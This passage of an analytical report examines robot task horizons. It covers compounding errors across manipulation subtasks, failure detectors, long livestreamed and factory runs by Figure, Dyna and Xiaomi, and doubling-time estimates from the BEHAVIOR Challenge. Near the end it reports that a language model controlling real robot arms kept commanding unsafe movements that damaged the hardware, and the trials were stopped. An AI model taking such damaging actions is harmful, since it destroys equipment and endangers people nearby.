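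The fruit job avoids this problem because Wen and colleagues report its SSR separately. The ordinary policy completed 41 of the 53 subtasks it attempted (77.36%), and the adapted one completed 52 of 57 (91.22%). Each unfinished run contains exactly one failure, so the ordinary policy finished 8 of its 20 runs and the adapted one finished 15 of 20. If each subtask succeeded independently at these rates, the expected numbers would be 9.3 and 15.2, which are close to the actual results. The policies completed an average of 2.05 and 2.60 subtasks per run, slightly above the predicted 1.83 and 2.50. The ordinary policy thus got further than expected on average but finished slightly less often, which happens when failures come late in the sequence. With only 20 runs, that could easily be chance.

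Wen and colleagues also ran longer sequences in simulation, with 100 runs in each of five environments. The adapted policy had a mean SSR of 86.7%. Using that single rate everywhere predicts an average length of 5.1 subtasks, but the robot completed 7.35. Solving the formula for each environment separately gives very different rates:

| Job | Subtasks requested | Average completed in order | Implied success per subtask |
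|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing buttons | 6 | 5.79 | 99% |
| Placing blocks on mats | 18 | 13.06 | 97% |
| Swapping blocks | 14 | 9.97 | 95% |
| Covering and uncovering blocks | 12 | 5.82 | 88% |
| Picking up objects | 10 | 2.11 | 68% |

These implied rates average 89%, close to the measured 86.7%. The independence assumption therefore works fairly well within one kind of job. The large error in the first prediction came from using one rate for all five. The kind of manipulation matters more than the number of steps here, since the robot got through 13 placements but only two pickups.

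### When one step spoils the next

The multiplication model works only if *p* is measured on steps performed in sequence. In the same simulated environments, the ordinary π0.5 policy succeeded in 85.0% of isolated trials. If the subtasks were independent, the policy would complete an average of about 4.7 subtasks per sequence at that rate. When Wen and colleagues gave it an instruction covering the whole sequence, it completed an average of 0.93.

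Much of this loss came from the policy having to select the next step itself. When Orchestra gave the same policy one subtask at a time, the average length rose to 3.60, but the SSR was still only 76.0%, nine points below the isolated rate. The adapted policy had a similar gap, with 95.2% in isolation and 86.7% in sequence. Compounded over ten steps, those two rates would give 61% and 24% full success.

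Poor timing of the switch between subtasks can't explain much of the remaining gap. Using the simulator's exact completion signal instead of a learned detector raised the average length only from 7.350 to 7.374. A more likely cause is how each step leaves the scene. When the robot uncovers a block, for example, it puts the cover down nearby, and the next instruction may be to put the cover back. A cover that landed at an awkward angle is harder to grasp, even though the first step counted as a success.

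The number of objects can matter more than the length of the task. In *DexSuite*, Houssaini, He and colleagues (2026) trained several imitation-learning policies to control a gripper and multi-fingered hands in simulation. One method, ACT, learned from camera images to control the Allegro hand. It moved a pan successfully in 89% of attempts but never completed a stack, even though the two tasks have similar horizons of 500 and 600 steps, or about 25 and 30 seconds at the rate of the recordings. If the failure rate were constant over time, success would fall only from 89% at 25 seconds to 87% at 30 seconds.

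The best policy with either the gripper or the hand completed the stack in 16% of attempts. Houssaini and colleagues also recorded where another 50 runs per setup ended. Between 22% and 30% of stacking runs failed at the first placement, and 12% to 24% at the second object. On a task with several pieces of fruit, 24% of runs failed at the second piece.

Stacking also requires more precision than moving a pan, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a second object. A fairer baseline might be the best stacking policy's 65% success rate on ordinary pick-and-place with a gripper. At that rate, two independent jobs would both succeed 42% of the time, still far above 16%. The remaining difference could come partly from the precision required for the final placement and partly from the difficulty of starting again from wherever the first object and the gripper ended up.

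### Drift away from the demonstrations

A similar problem, called compounding error, can develop within a single step. An imitation-learning policy trains on situations its demonstrators reached. When it makes a small error, it enters a slightly unfamiliar situation, where its next movement is likely to be worse.

The classic error bound shows how bad this could get. Suppose the policy makes *T* decisions, and in situations from the demonstrations it chooses wrongly with probability ε. Its first error could come at any decision *t*. In the worst case, every movement after that is wrong too, so

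$$E[\text{wrong movements}] \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1) \;=\; \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \;\le\; \varepsilon T^2$$

A robot that makes 30 decisions a second, with one error in every 10,000 decisions, could make up to 4.5 wrong movements on average in a ten-second task and up to 18 in a twenty-second task. If the robot can always recover from an error within a fixed number of decisions, the number of wrong movements grows only in proportion to the task's length.

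The bound applies to wrong movements, not failed jobs. The chance of making at least one error is at most ε*T*, so if any error ruins the job, the multiplication model already covers this case. Drift has a further effect when the robot survives an error but becomes more likely to make another. The failure rate λ then rises during the job, and success falls faster than exponentially.

*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested how much drift matters in practice by examining a common design choice. Many policies predict a series of movements and carry out several of them before using new camera images. The usual justification is that fewer decisions leave fewer chances to drift. If that is why the approach helps, its advantage should shrink once the training data covers more of the situations the policy encounters.

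In a simulated furniture task, the robot had to pick up a table leg, insert it and screw it in. One set of demonstrations came from a program that chose each movement based on the current and previous frames, which the policy also received. When trained on 100 of these demonstrations, the policy did best when it carried out four movements between observations, which suggests that drift mattered. With 200 or more, it did best when it observed the scene after every movement.

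Zeng and colleagues then added three rounds of corrections, each with 40 demonstrations of recovering from the policy's own failures. The corrections changed the best interval only slightly. So drift was a serious problem on this task when data was scarce, and a smaller one otherwise. The direct comparison between drift and other causes covers only this task, and demonstrations of a longer household job would have many more situations to cover.

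When trained on human demonstrations, the policy still needed to carry out several movements between observations. People pause and realign parts for reasons that two frames don't show, and a policy that sees only those frames can't tell how long it has paused or how often it has realigned the leg. Although each movement looked reasonable by itself, the policy sometimes hovered over the leg or repeated the alignment until time ran out.

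### The same view at different stages

A robot looking at a closed microwave can't tell from the current image whether the popcorn is already inside. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (Agarwal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) includes a task built around this problem. The robot has to push a block from one side of a table to the centre, move away, and then push it back to the side it came from. Once the block is in the centre, the current image doesn't show where it started.

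Policies with a short history could push the block to the centre and back out, but they couldn't reliably choose the right side. Policies with a longer history usually chose correctly if they managed the pushing. Scoring the pushing and the choice of side separately helps show whether the robot lacked dexterity or memory, which a single success rate would not.

Counting causes the same difficulty. In a simulated test where the robot had to press buttons a set number of times, Orchestra succeeded in 97% of trials, while π0.5 by itself never succeeded. Orchestra has a list of subtasks and moves to the next one when its progress network predicts that the current one is complete, so the policy doesn't have to count. The BEHAVIOR winners' stage tracking and Physical Intelligence's written notes serve the same purpose.

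### Failures that the robot doesn't notice

A robot can retry a failed step only if it detects the failure. *MotorMind* tested this ability with 80 yes-or-no questions about whether a robot had completed a step, each with two camera images. GPT-6 Astra answered 82.5% correctly. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the faster model that controlled the robot in the main experiments, answered 65% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

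This may help explain why longer time limits didn't raise the system's success rate. Even with a one-hour limit, the average attempt lasted just under five minutes, and false claims of completion were a major source of failure.

Removing parts of the system gives a rough idea of how much checking and recovery contribute:

| Version of the system | Success |
|---|---|
| Complete | 66.7% |
| Without the separate check on outcomes | 60.0% |
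| Without replanning after a failure | 36.7% |

Judging by the success rates, each version was probably run about 30 times. If so, the check accounts for only two extra successes, too few to be confident that it helped, while replanning accounts for nine. Trying something else after a failure seems to help much more than one additional check, at least on these short tabletop tasks. On a real arm, the complete system placed objects correctly in 92% of trials in which a person moved or replaced something during the attempt.

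### How much do the remedies help?

A longer history helps the policy most when the next movement depends on the past. In Wen and colleagues' simulated sequences, removing recent frames from the adapted policy cut the average number of subtasks completed from 7.35 to 3.76. The effect was largest for placing blocks on mats, where the average fell from 13.06 to 4.19. Their progress network also improved with more frames, switching to the next subtask at the right time in 77.0% of cases with one frame and 96.6% with six. If a ten-step job needed every switch to be on time, those rates would give 7% and 71% success.

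The gain was smaller on Zeng and colleagues' furniture task. With 1,000 demonstrations, the best long-history policy succeeded 93.2% of the time and the best short-history policy 90.6%. If the failure rate is constant, the long-history policy's horizon is still 40% longer.

A longer history also makes learning harder, because the policy's inputs are more complicated. When Agarwal and colleagues halved the usual amount of training data, long-history policies did worse than short-history ones on the pushing task, even though the task required memory. The long-history policies had trouble with the pushing itself. The researchers reduced the problem by training each policy on a mixture of short and long histories. With little data, this gave success rates 1.25 to 2 times as high as the best result from lengthening the history alone.

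Detecting failures could let a robot retry a job that it would otherwise lose. *Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector trained to warn of failure while the robot is still working. A world model predicts the results of the policy's next movements, and a second network uses these predictions to estimate whether the attempt will fail. The training data needs only a label of success or failure for each whole attempt, so nobody has to mark when the attempt went wrong.

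The detector's score is its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures it flags and the share of successes it does not flag. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Benchmark | Average length of a successful attempt | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long | 253 steps | 0.94 |
| ManiSkill-Long | 1,484 steps | 0.80 |
| Four BEHAVIOR tasks | 8,557 steps | 0.78 |

Detection is therefore less accurate on the longer benchmarks, where it would be most useful. The three benchmarks also differ in policies and environments, so length may not be the only reason. Zhang and colleagues report results for the alarm setting that was most accurate in cross-validation, so these scores are probably somewhat optimistic.

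A failure detector with a score of 0.78 could still be useful. Suppose a robot completes 48% of its attempts, as the BEHAVIOR winner did, and starts over once if the detector raises an alarm. If the detector flags 78% of failures and wrongly stops 22% of the attempts that would have succeeded, overall success rises to 62%. A perfect detector would raise it to 73%. Both figures assume that the robot can restore the scene without an intervention.

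Memory and detection do not make a robot better at grasping. Wen and colleagues sorted 65 failures of their complete system on the real robot by cause. Poorly executed movements, such as knocking an apple away or toppling a number plate, caused 57 of them. Misjudged progress caused four, pointing to the wrong object caused three, and a bad plan caused one. Larchenko and colleagues also found that most of the BEHAVIOR failures they reviewed came from clumsy movements. For systems that already have help with planning and memory, the largest remaining gains are likely to come from better physical skill.

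Reinforcement learning is one way to improve that skill. The robot attempts a job many times, and training makes the movements that led to good results more likely. Physical Intelligence trained π\*0.6, a version of π0.6, this way. In principle this suits long jobs, because the robot practises in situations created by its own mistakes, including objects left in awkward positions that a skilled demonstrator would have avoided.

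Zeng and colleagues' corrections had a similar aim, although people or a scripted program supplied the right movements. Over three rounds, the corrections mainly reduced missed insertions and errors in screwing in the leg. They didn't stop the endless realigning, because the policy still used only two frames. Policies may therefore need a longer history of frames as well as practice.

In the constant-failure model, halving the failure rate λ doubles the horizon at every level of reliability. A robot that finishes half of its six-minute jobs would need to cut its failure rate by a factor of 69, or halve it about six times, to finish 99% of them.

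## Is an eight-hour shift an eight-hour task?

In November 2026, the electronics and car maker Xiaomi announced that its humanoid robot "takes on an 8-hour task", in a post reproduced in Estado de Minas' *Xiaomi anuncia jornada de oito horas de robô humanoide em fábrica* (2026). The job was to move trim panels from containers to racks at Xiaomi's car factory. By METR's definition, this is a short task repeated for eight hours. The other long runs that robot companies publicised in 2025 and 2026 were also repeated short tasks. A robot that fails half of its six-minute chores could still work for days at such a job, because a mistake with one panel rarely affects the next.

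### Eight days of packages

The longest of these runs came from Figure, a Californian company that builds humanoid robots. Scott Walter, who works for the investment fund RoboStrategy, had said that humanoids would have "limited utility" until they could work a full shift at human pace. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, replied that he would show them doing so in a livestream the next day, according to Money.bg's *Хуманоидни роботи вече са на пълно работно време в склад*. The stream began on 13 May 2026.

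One robot at a time stood at a conveyor belt. For each package, it had to find the barcode, pick the package up and put it on the belt with the barcode facing down. Figure had planned to stop after eight hours but kept extending the run. Heise online's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment* reports that it reached 200 hours and 249,560 packages, an average of one every 2.9 seconds. The robots took 2.6 seconds per package in the first ten minutes, so the average for the whole run was only about a tenth slower.

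Figure also held a ten-hour contest between people and robots. InfoCity reports that the people handled 12,926 packages and the robots 12,757, while heise online reports 12,924 and 12,732. Both give the robots' average as 2.83 seconds per package, which fits heise online's total slightly better. The people took a 30-minute lunch and two ten-minute breaks. If the ten hours included those breaks, they averaged about 2.55 seconds per package while working, about a tenth faster than the robots.

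That is still much closer to human speed than the teleoperated robots in earlier sections, which took three to six times as long as a person using bare hands. Tech Times (2026) describes a setting that Figure calls "sport mode", which lets the policy move faster than the people who demonstrated the task. Robots can therefore avoid a slowdown of three to six times, at least on a simple job that the developer has worked on for a year.

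A battery lasts about four hours, so the run needed roughly 50 changes of robot. When its charge ran low, the working robot walked to a charging station and another took over. techAU, which described the stream after 64 hours, noted that the incoming robot paused for a couple of seconds to look over the packages and then carried on. If a robot got stuck or met a situation too unlike its training, the software triggered an automatic reset. Glitchwire reports that Adcock told viewers they would occasionally see these resets. Figure did not publish how many there were.

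Adcock also said there were no failures, though he can't have been counting mishandled packages, and Figure gave no error rate. Infobae's *Robots humanoides trabajaron 24 horas, lo transmitieron en vivo* (2026) reports that some boxes fell to the floor and the robot could not recover them. An outside expert cited in Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* saw packages with the barcode facing the wrong way and one that a robot knocked off the belt. techAU's writer thought every package left the station correctly oriented, which shows how easily a casual viewer can miss errors at this speed.

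TechRadar reported that some viewers doubted the robots were working without remote control. Figure says no one was controlling them remotely, but it ran the test itself. However, the company announced the stream in advance and showed it live, so it couldn't pick the best of many recordings.

The stream is little evidence of how well the robots would perform with unfamiliar objects or in unfamiliar places. The robots worked in Figure's own building, and the belt carried the packages back to the chute, so they handled the same ones repeatedly. The total of 249,560 is therefore the number of times the robots handled a package, and the number of different packages was far smaller. Figure had also shown the same task a year earlier, in a one-hour video.

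### Napkins and car parts

Folding a napkin takes much longer than turning over a package. In April 2025, the Californian start-up Dyna Robotics introduced DYNA-1, a model that controls a pair of fixed robot arms. The arms had to take a cloth napkin from a stack, fold it four times and put it in a bin. *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins* (Pierce, 2025) reports that they folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, at 60% of human speed and with a success rate of 99.4%. SiliconANGLE (2025) gives the total as more than 700. According to the company's announcement, reposted by SuperX, nobody intervened and the napkins scored 4.3 out of 5 on a quality scale set by the client.

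The robot folded 850 napkins at about 102 seconds each. A person working at the stated human speed would take about 61 seconds, which seems slow for four folds, so Dyna may have compared its robot with an unhurried worker.

The gripper often pulls several napkins off the stack at once. The robot then has to separate them, or the mistake spoils the next fold as well. Dyna trained DYNA-1 with a reward model, a network that scores how well the robot is doing, and used the scores to help it detect and recover from errors. According to Robotics & Automation News (2025), the robot first needed frequent help, then worked alone for eight hours, then for 24 hours at a low rate, and finally for more than 24 hours at a high rate. The robot ran for longer at each stage, but each task was still to fold one napkin.

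Dyna has since put its robots into hotels and laundries, where they work up to 16 hours a day, according to heise online. In January 2026, Dyna said its robot had folded over 200,000 towels in three months at a laundry in Sacramento. If a single robot folded them all, working 16 hours a day, it averaged about one towel every 26 seconds. These are the company's own figures, but a paying customer's laundry is a better test than a demonstration in the developer's building.

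Xiaomi's run is the hardest of the three to assess. The panels are large and flexible, and the robots had to rack them in the order the cars would reach the assembly line. Innovation Post's *Xiaomi ci riesce* counts 8 hours and 5 minutes of work by two humanoids in the company's video, with recharging stops after 3:02 and 6:03. Xiaomi didn't say how long the stops lasted, so the whole run could have taken much longer than eight hours. When one humanoid dropped a panel, a wheeled robot with a humanoid upper body picked it up.

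Xiaomi says the robot met the workstation's needs for the day, but the company has not published the number of panels, the success rate or the number of human interventions. It released more figures for a three-hour test in March 2026, in which a humanoid placed self-tapping nuts for a machine to tighten and succeeded on both sides of the workstation in 90.2% of cycles. The line allowed 76 seconds per cycle, or about 142 cycles in three hours, so about 14 cycles failed, or one every 13 minutes. In July, Xiaomi reported a 98% success rate on harder tasks.

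### Run length and task length

METR excludes repeated work because a task should be a coherent unit that can't easily be split into independent pieces. Its example of a single task that takes hours is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

Package sorting fails this test completely. With enough workers and belts, people could sort Figure's 249,560 packages in three seconds. Washing up can't be split so finely, because somebody has to wash, dry and put away each plate in that order. The table compares the length of each run with the time per item.

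| Run | Length of run | Robot's time per item | Person's time per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure, packages | 200 hours | 2.9 seconds | 2.8 seconds |
| Dyna, napkins | 24 hours | 102 seconds | About 61 seconds |
| Xiaomi, nuts | 3 hours | 76 seconds per cycle | Not published |
| Xiaomi, panels | 8 hours 5 minutes | Not published | Not published |

Dyna's run was about an eighth as long as Figure's, but each of its tasks was more than 20 times as long. It is also better evidence about horizons, because DYNA-1 succeeded more than 99% of the time on a task that takes a person about a minute. Under the constant-failure-rate model, the 2026 BEHAVIOR winner would be that reliable only on chores of about five seconds. Long practice on one job evidently makes a policy more reliable than policies for 100 different chores. But the run doesn't show how DYNA-1 would do on a ten-minute job.

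The order of the cars links Xiaomi's panels to each other, but the factory's control system tracks that order, so the robot probably needs to know only which panel comes next. If so, placing 500 panels would need no more memory than placing one.

Figure's demonstrations show the difference between the two kinds of length. In January 2026, one of its robots took four minutes to unload a dishwasher, put the dishes away, reload the machine and start it, all without help. Figure claimed that no humanoid had completed a longer autonomous task. The package run, on the same Helix-02 software, lasted 3,000 times as long, but only the dishwasher job required the robot to connect many different steps.

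Xiaomi's experiments in staff apartments might include a longer connected job, but reports of them differ. *Гуманоидные роботы Xiaomi уже работают по 8 часов на заводе* (2026) describes more than 50 consecutive actions in three rooms over more than 30 minutes. If the actions all belonged to one job and the robot was three to six times slower than a person, the job would take a person five to ten minutes, longer than the kitchen jobs of Physical Intelligence's robots. *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory* (Maxam, 2026) instead describes more than 50 chains of tasks in a 30-minute trial, which would mean that each chain averaged only about 36 seconds. Neither report gives a success rate.

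### Perfect shifts and unattended shifts

A robot with a success rate of *s* per item has an *s*^*N* chance of handling *N* items without an error, by the same multiplication as for steps in a sequence. At Figure's pace, a robot handles about 10,000 packages in eight hours.

| Success per package | Expected errors in 10,000 | Chance of a faultless shift |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | Effectively zero |
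| 99.9% | 10 | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.999% | 0.1 | 90% |

The robot would need a success rate of 99.993% to have an even chance of finishing a shift without an error. That is one error in about 14,400 packages, or one every 11 or 12 hours. Observers of Figure's stream noticed several errors, including a wrongly oriented box near the beginning, so the robots were almost certainly less accurate than this.

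Dyna's robot had only a 0.6% chance of folding 850 napkins without an error (0.994^850), and a success rate of 99.4% implies about five bad ones. It still worked for 24 hours without help, because a badly folded napkin doesn't stop the next one. The success rate per item therefore can't tell an employer how often a person has to step in. That also depends on the share of errors that stop the line. If *e* is the chance of an error on each item and *c* is the share of errors that need a person, then

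$$P(\text{no intervention}) = (1-ec)^N \approx e^{-Nec}$$

where the *e* on the right, with *Nec* in its exponent, is the mathematical constant 2.718. Suppose one robot mishandles 1% of its 10,000 packages, but only one error in a thousand stops the line. It makes 100 errors per shift and has a 90% chance of needing no help. Another robot mishandles only 0.1%, but half of its errors stop the line. It makes ten errors and needs help about five times, so its chance of an unattended shift is under 1%. A warehouse that can catch misplaced packages further down the belt would probably prefer the first robot, even though it makes ten times as many errors.

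Figure's and Dyna's runs put rough limits on the intervention rate. If interventions come at a constant rate and none occurred in *T* hours, the rate is below about 3/*T* per hour with 95% confidence. If Adcock's "no failures" means that nobody had to step in, Figure's 200 hours imply fewer than one intervention per 67 hours, and at least an 89% chance of getting through an eight-hour shift unaided. Dyna's rate over 24 hours could be as high as one intervention per eight hours, which would leave only a 37% chance. Dyna also released its result after the run, so it could have chosen its best day.

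How long a robot works without intervention depends on what counts as an intervention. At Figure's belt, a package that falls on the floor leaves the loop, and the robot can continue with the rest. In a warehouse, somebody would have to pick it up because it belongs to a customer. Xiaomi's factory had another robot available to pick up dropped items, which is more realistic but also suggests that the company expected drops.

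### Which measure would an employer use?

Much paid physical work means repeating the same task, so an employer could reasonably ignore the task horizon. A robot that finishes half of its five-minute kitchen jobs has a longer horizon than one that only turns packages over, but a restaurant couldn't leave it unsupervised. Dyna's customers use robots for jobs of a minute or less. They need the robot to keep running and each item to be cheap and good enough. SiliconANGLE notes that errors that need manual troubleshooting raise costs and cause downtime, which reduces output.

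A simple formula for the cost per item includes all of these:

$$\text{Cost per item} = \frac{R + I\,k_I + E\,k_E}{N}$$

Here *R* is the cost of running the robot for an hour, *I* is the number of interventions per hour, *E* is the number of wrongly handled items per hour, the two *k*s are the costs of each intervention and each error, and *N* is now the number of items per hour. Suppose, using invented prices, that the robot costs $10 an hour, each intervention costs $5 and each wrongly handled package costs 50 cents. If the robot handles 1,250 packages an hour and needs one intervention every ten hours, each package costs 1.3 cents when 1% are handled wrongly and 3.3 cents when 5% are. A person paid $25 an hour and working at the contest pace costs 1.9 cents per package, before counting their mistakes. Whether the robot is worth buying could depend on its error rate, which Figure didn't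 publish.

Figure itself used measures of this kind when its previous model worked at a BMW plant in South Carolina. The robots loaded sheet-metal parts for welding, three per cycle and to within 5 millimetres. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* lists three targets: a cycle of 84 seconds, correct placement in more than 99% of cycles, and no interventions during a shift. The company reports that the robots loaded over 90,000 parts in more than 1,250 hours, but not how often they met the targets. That is an average of about one cycle every 150 seconds, though the robots may have spent some of that time waiting for the line. The forearm broke more often than any other part of the robot. This deployment is better evidence of endurance than the livestream, because the robots had to fit into a working factory for months.

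Repetition also makes a robot easier to improve. Humanoid's *KinetIQ Ascend* describes how the robot maker used reinforcement learning on a single job, lifting a storage box off a table with both arms. By the company's own figures, success rose from 78% to 99% and throughput more than doubled after only days of practice on the robot. Training the company's picking model on one object also improved its performance with objects it had not practised on, so practice on a narrow job may also help a robot handle new objects.

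For a fixed workstation, interventions per hour and cost per item probably predict automation better than the task horizon does. The horizon matters more for the rest of the job. The expert quoted by Humanoid.guide pointed out that Figure's robots did only one small part of package sorting. People who work on a belt also clear jams, deal with torn labels and track down missing packages, and some of these tasks take several minutes of connected steps.

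An employer may not need robots that can do such work. If a belt jams once every two hours and a person takes three minutes to clear it, each robot needs 1.5 minutes of human help per hour, and one attendant could in principle look after 40 robots. A household with one robot has no such attendant, so the robot would have to deal with the spilled milk itself or leave it until someone comes home.

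## How fast is the horizon growing?

Results from the BEHAVIOR Challenge suggest that the horizon for simulated chores doubled about every five to thirteen months between 2025 and 2026. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how steeply success falls as chores get longer, and only two competitions have taken place. The horizon METR measures for software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, so the horizon for robots could be growing faster than that or much more slowly.

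### A doubling time for scores

Nobody appears to have published a doubling time for a robot's task horizon. The closest figure is 53.9 days. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculated it from scores on six short tasks, using language models released between July and October 2026.

Nine general language models controlled a real two-armed robot in tasks such as stacking bowls, putting the cap on a pen and storing objects in a safe. Each model chose target positions for the grippers one action at a time, with at most 40 actions per attempt. Attempts could earn partial credit. In the safe task, storing each of the three objects earned 25%, and so did closing the lid. The researchers tested 15 combinations of model and settings, with 20 attempts at each task. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the average score against release date, using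 only the combinations that had set a new record.

So the average score doubled every 53.9 days, while the tasks stayed the same length. Even if these scores were rates of full success, how much a doubling lengthens the horizon would depend on the starting score. At a *β* of 1, going from 3% to 6% would lengthen the horizon by about one doubling, going from 24% to 48% by one and a half, and going from 48% to 96% by nearly five. The score also can't keep doubling, because the best model already scored 48.4% and would reach 100% in about eight weeks at the fitted rate.

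The improvement came largely from more efficient grasping. Leet and colleagues found that the models usually identified the right next step but differed in how much they got done in 40 actions. Two of the weaker models closed the gripper on nothing in 59% and 64% of their grasps, compared with 32% to 39% for three of the stronger ones. The five stronger models stacked the bowls in at least 70% of attempts, and the four weaker ones in at most 25%. Because the models fall into two groups, a single jump in grasping ability might explain the results as well as steady exponential growth does.

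The action limit also lowers the scores, and Leet and colleagues expect that allowing more actions would almost certainly raise completion rates. They cite a study by Jia and colleagues in which GPT-6 Astra could also write its own control programs and succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight setups on the same kind of arm. Those attempts took tens of minutes and cost tens of dollars, but the successful ones would still count under METR's method.

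The 95% interval for the doubling time is 36.1 to 59.5 days. It accounts for luck in individual attempts but not for the choice of tasks, because it uses the same six throughout. The estimate is also sensitive to small differences in performance. Google's Gemini 4 Argon set the last record by 0.13 percentage points, and in simulated repeats of the experiment where it didn't set a record, the doubling time was typically about 42 days instead of 53.

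### A doubling time from the BEHAVIOR Challenge

The BEHAVIOR Challenge is better suited to this question because it reports full success and used the same 50 chores in both years. In the horizon formula, the log-odds of success are

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\,(\ln h - \ln t)$$

If the tasks don't change, *t* is the same in both years and cancels when we subtract one year from the other. The number of times the horizon doubled is then

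$$D = \frac{1}{\beta\ln 2}\left(\ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2} - \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}\right)$$

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates in the two years. The quantity *β* ln 2 is the drop in log-odds each time the task length doubles. Because *t* cancels, we don't need to know how long the chores take, or to correct for teleoperation if the correction is the same for short and long chores.

On the public scenes, the 2025 winner completed 11.2% of its attempts at the 50 chores, and the 2026 runner-up completed 38.1%. The odds of success rose from 0.126 to 0.616, a factor of 4.9, and the log-odds rose by 1.59. The horizon therefore grew by a factor of 4.9 (2.3 doublings) if *β* is 1, or 2.2 (1.1 doublings) if *β* is 2.

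The table gives doubling times for several versions of the comparison, assuming twelve months between the competitions.

| Comparison on the 50 shared chores | Success | β = 1 | β = 1.5 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 winner to 2026 runner-up | 11.2% to 38.1% | 5.2 months | 7.9 months | 10.5 months |
| 2025 runner-up to 2026 runner-up | 14.4% to 38.1% | 6.4 months | 9.6 months | 12.8 months |
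| 2025 winner to 2026 runner-up, allowing for the time limit | 11.2% to 43.1% | 4.6 months | 7.0 months | 9.3 months |
| 2025 winner to 2026 winner, private scenes | 12.4% to about 45% | 4.7 months | 7.1 months | 9.4 months |

The third row adjusts for the shorter time limit in 2026. I assumed that the old limit would have raised the runner-up's success rate by five percentage points. The true effect could be smaller, because the runner-up's successful attempts usually finished well within the shorter limit. But that doesn't tell us how many of its failed attempts would have succeeded with a few more minutes.

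The last row compares the two winners. The 2026 winner succeeded in 48.2% of attempts across all 100 chores. Its rate on the original 50 isn't public, so I estimated it by assuming the original chores were harder for the winner by the same amount, in log-odds, as for the runner-up.

The slope, *β*, affects the doubling time more than any of these adjustments. Estimates in earlier sections were 0.9 or 1.5 for BEHAVIOR chores and about 2.2 for LIBERO, so values from 1 to 2 are plausible. But the data for individual chores were too scattered to rule out 0.5, which would make the first row's doubling time 2.6 months, or 3, which would make it 16 months. Sampling error matters less, giving that row a 95% interval of about 6.6 to 9.7 months at a *β* of 1.5 if the attempts are independent.

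### Where the gain came from

Larchenko and colleagues come closest to comparing the same kind of model in both years. The learned policy they entered in 2026 started from a checkpoint of the 2025 winner. Its Q-score on the 50 shared chores rose from 0.260 to 0.371. Q-scores can't go into the formula, but the team also reviewed full success on ten of the chores. That rose from 20% to 36%, which corresponds to a doubling time of 10 months at a *β* of 1 and 21 months at a *β* of 2. Judging by these ten chores, improving an existing VLA accounts for only about half of the year's growth.

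Some of this gain came from a one-time correction to the training data. The team had found that operators often kept moving the robot after finishing a chore, and that the 2025 policy learned from those extra frames and sometimes stopped too early. They removed the extra frames for 2026. On the ten reviewed chores, failures from doing steps in the wrong order fell from 13.0 to 6.7 (the counts are fractional because some attempts failed for several reasons).

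Failures from clumsy movements rose slightly, from 29.8 to 32.2, probably because more attempts got far enough to reach the difficult movements. But Larchenko and colleagues observed that the new policy recovered from mistakes more often. For example, it dropped a beetroot, picked it up and carried on, although it had trained on no demonstrations of recovery. They credit the wider range of chores in training, which is a more encouraging source of growth because teams can keep adding chores.

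The rest of the growth came from new approaches. He and colleagues, the 2026 runners-up, used a world action model. It succeeded in 21.3% of attempts before they added specialised adapters and settings, and in 40.9% afterwards. I estimate that the unspecialised model accounts for about two fifths of the rise in log-odds since 2025, and specialisation for the rest. The split is rough, partly because the 2025 winner had also specialised, using four versions of its policy for different chores. Fitting a system to a fixed list of chores can bring only limited gains, but a new type of model could keep improving as teams train larger versions on more data. He and colleagues expect their approach to improve in this way.

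General language models are a third source of growth, and they can improve without new robot data. In SenseNova's test, GPT-6 Astra came close to the runner-up's success rate using notes on the demonstrations instead of training on them.

Until recently, better language models did little for robots. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, calls the link weak because existing vision-language models already recognised objects and understood commands well enough. It also suggests that future models could overtake conventional robotics research, either by controlling robots themselves or by improving how researchers train robot policies. Astra may be an early example of a model controlling robots itself. Leet and colleagues report that it outperformed all 40 published entries by robot policies in a simulated test of 42 tasks. The researchers also tried Astra on real arms, but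 stopped after 33 trials because it kept commanding unsafe movements that damaged the hardware.

If language models become the main source of growth, the horizon may rise in jumps when AI companies release new models. The average growth rate over one year would then be a poor predictor of growth the following year.

### Data and computing power

More demonstrations of the same chores can't explain the growth on BEHAVIOR. The organisers expanded the full training set from about 1,100 hours in 2025 to 1,950 hours in 2026, but all the new recordings were of the 50 new chores. Demonstrations of other chores may still have helped, as Larchenko and colleagues believe. The runner-up also trained its adapters on successful attempts by another team's robot.

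*Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026) measured the effect of data directly, on a two-armed household robot:

| Hours of expert demonstrations | Success |
|---|---|
| 30 | 34% |
| 120 | 84% |
| 160 | 82% |

Between 30 and 120 hours of data, the log-odds rose by 2.32, so four times as much data lengthened the horizon about 10 times at a *β* of 1, or about 3 times at a *β* of 2. The next 40 hours added nothing, although extending the line through the first two points would have given about 89% at 160 hours.

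The researchers attribute the remaining failures to drift into situations that expert demonstrations don't cover, and conclude that the robot needs human corrections instead. But corrections take a lot of work to collect. Larchenko and colleagues got a Q-score of 0.367 on a coffee-station chore with 70 recorded recoveries and 0.267 without them. The difference could easily be due to chance, and they found no efficient way to collect recoveries for 100 chores. They also noticed that longer training closed most of the gap without corrections.

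Computing power doesn't seem to be the main constraint. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the largest manipulation models typically train with about 1% of the computation used for leading models in other fields. Its estimate for π0, from October 2024, is 6.1 × 10²² arithmetic operations. Figure's Helix, from February 2025, used 8.8 × 10²². The estimate for π0.5, released about six months after π0, is the same as for π0, perhaps because both started from the same vision-language model. By this count, the improvement from π0 to π0.5 needed little or no extra computation.

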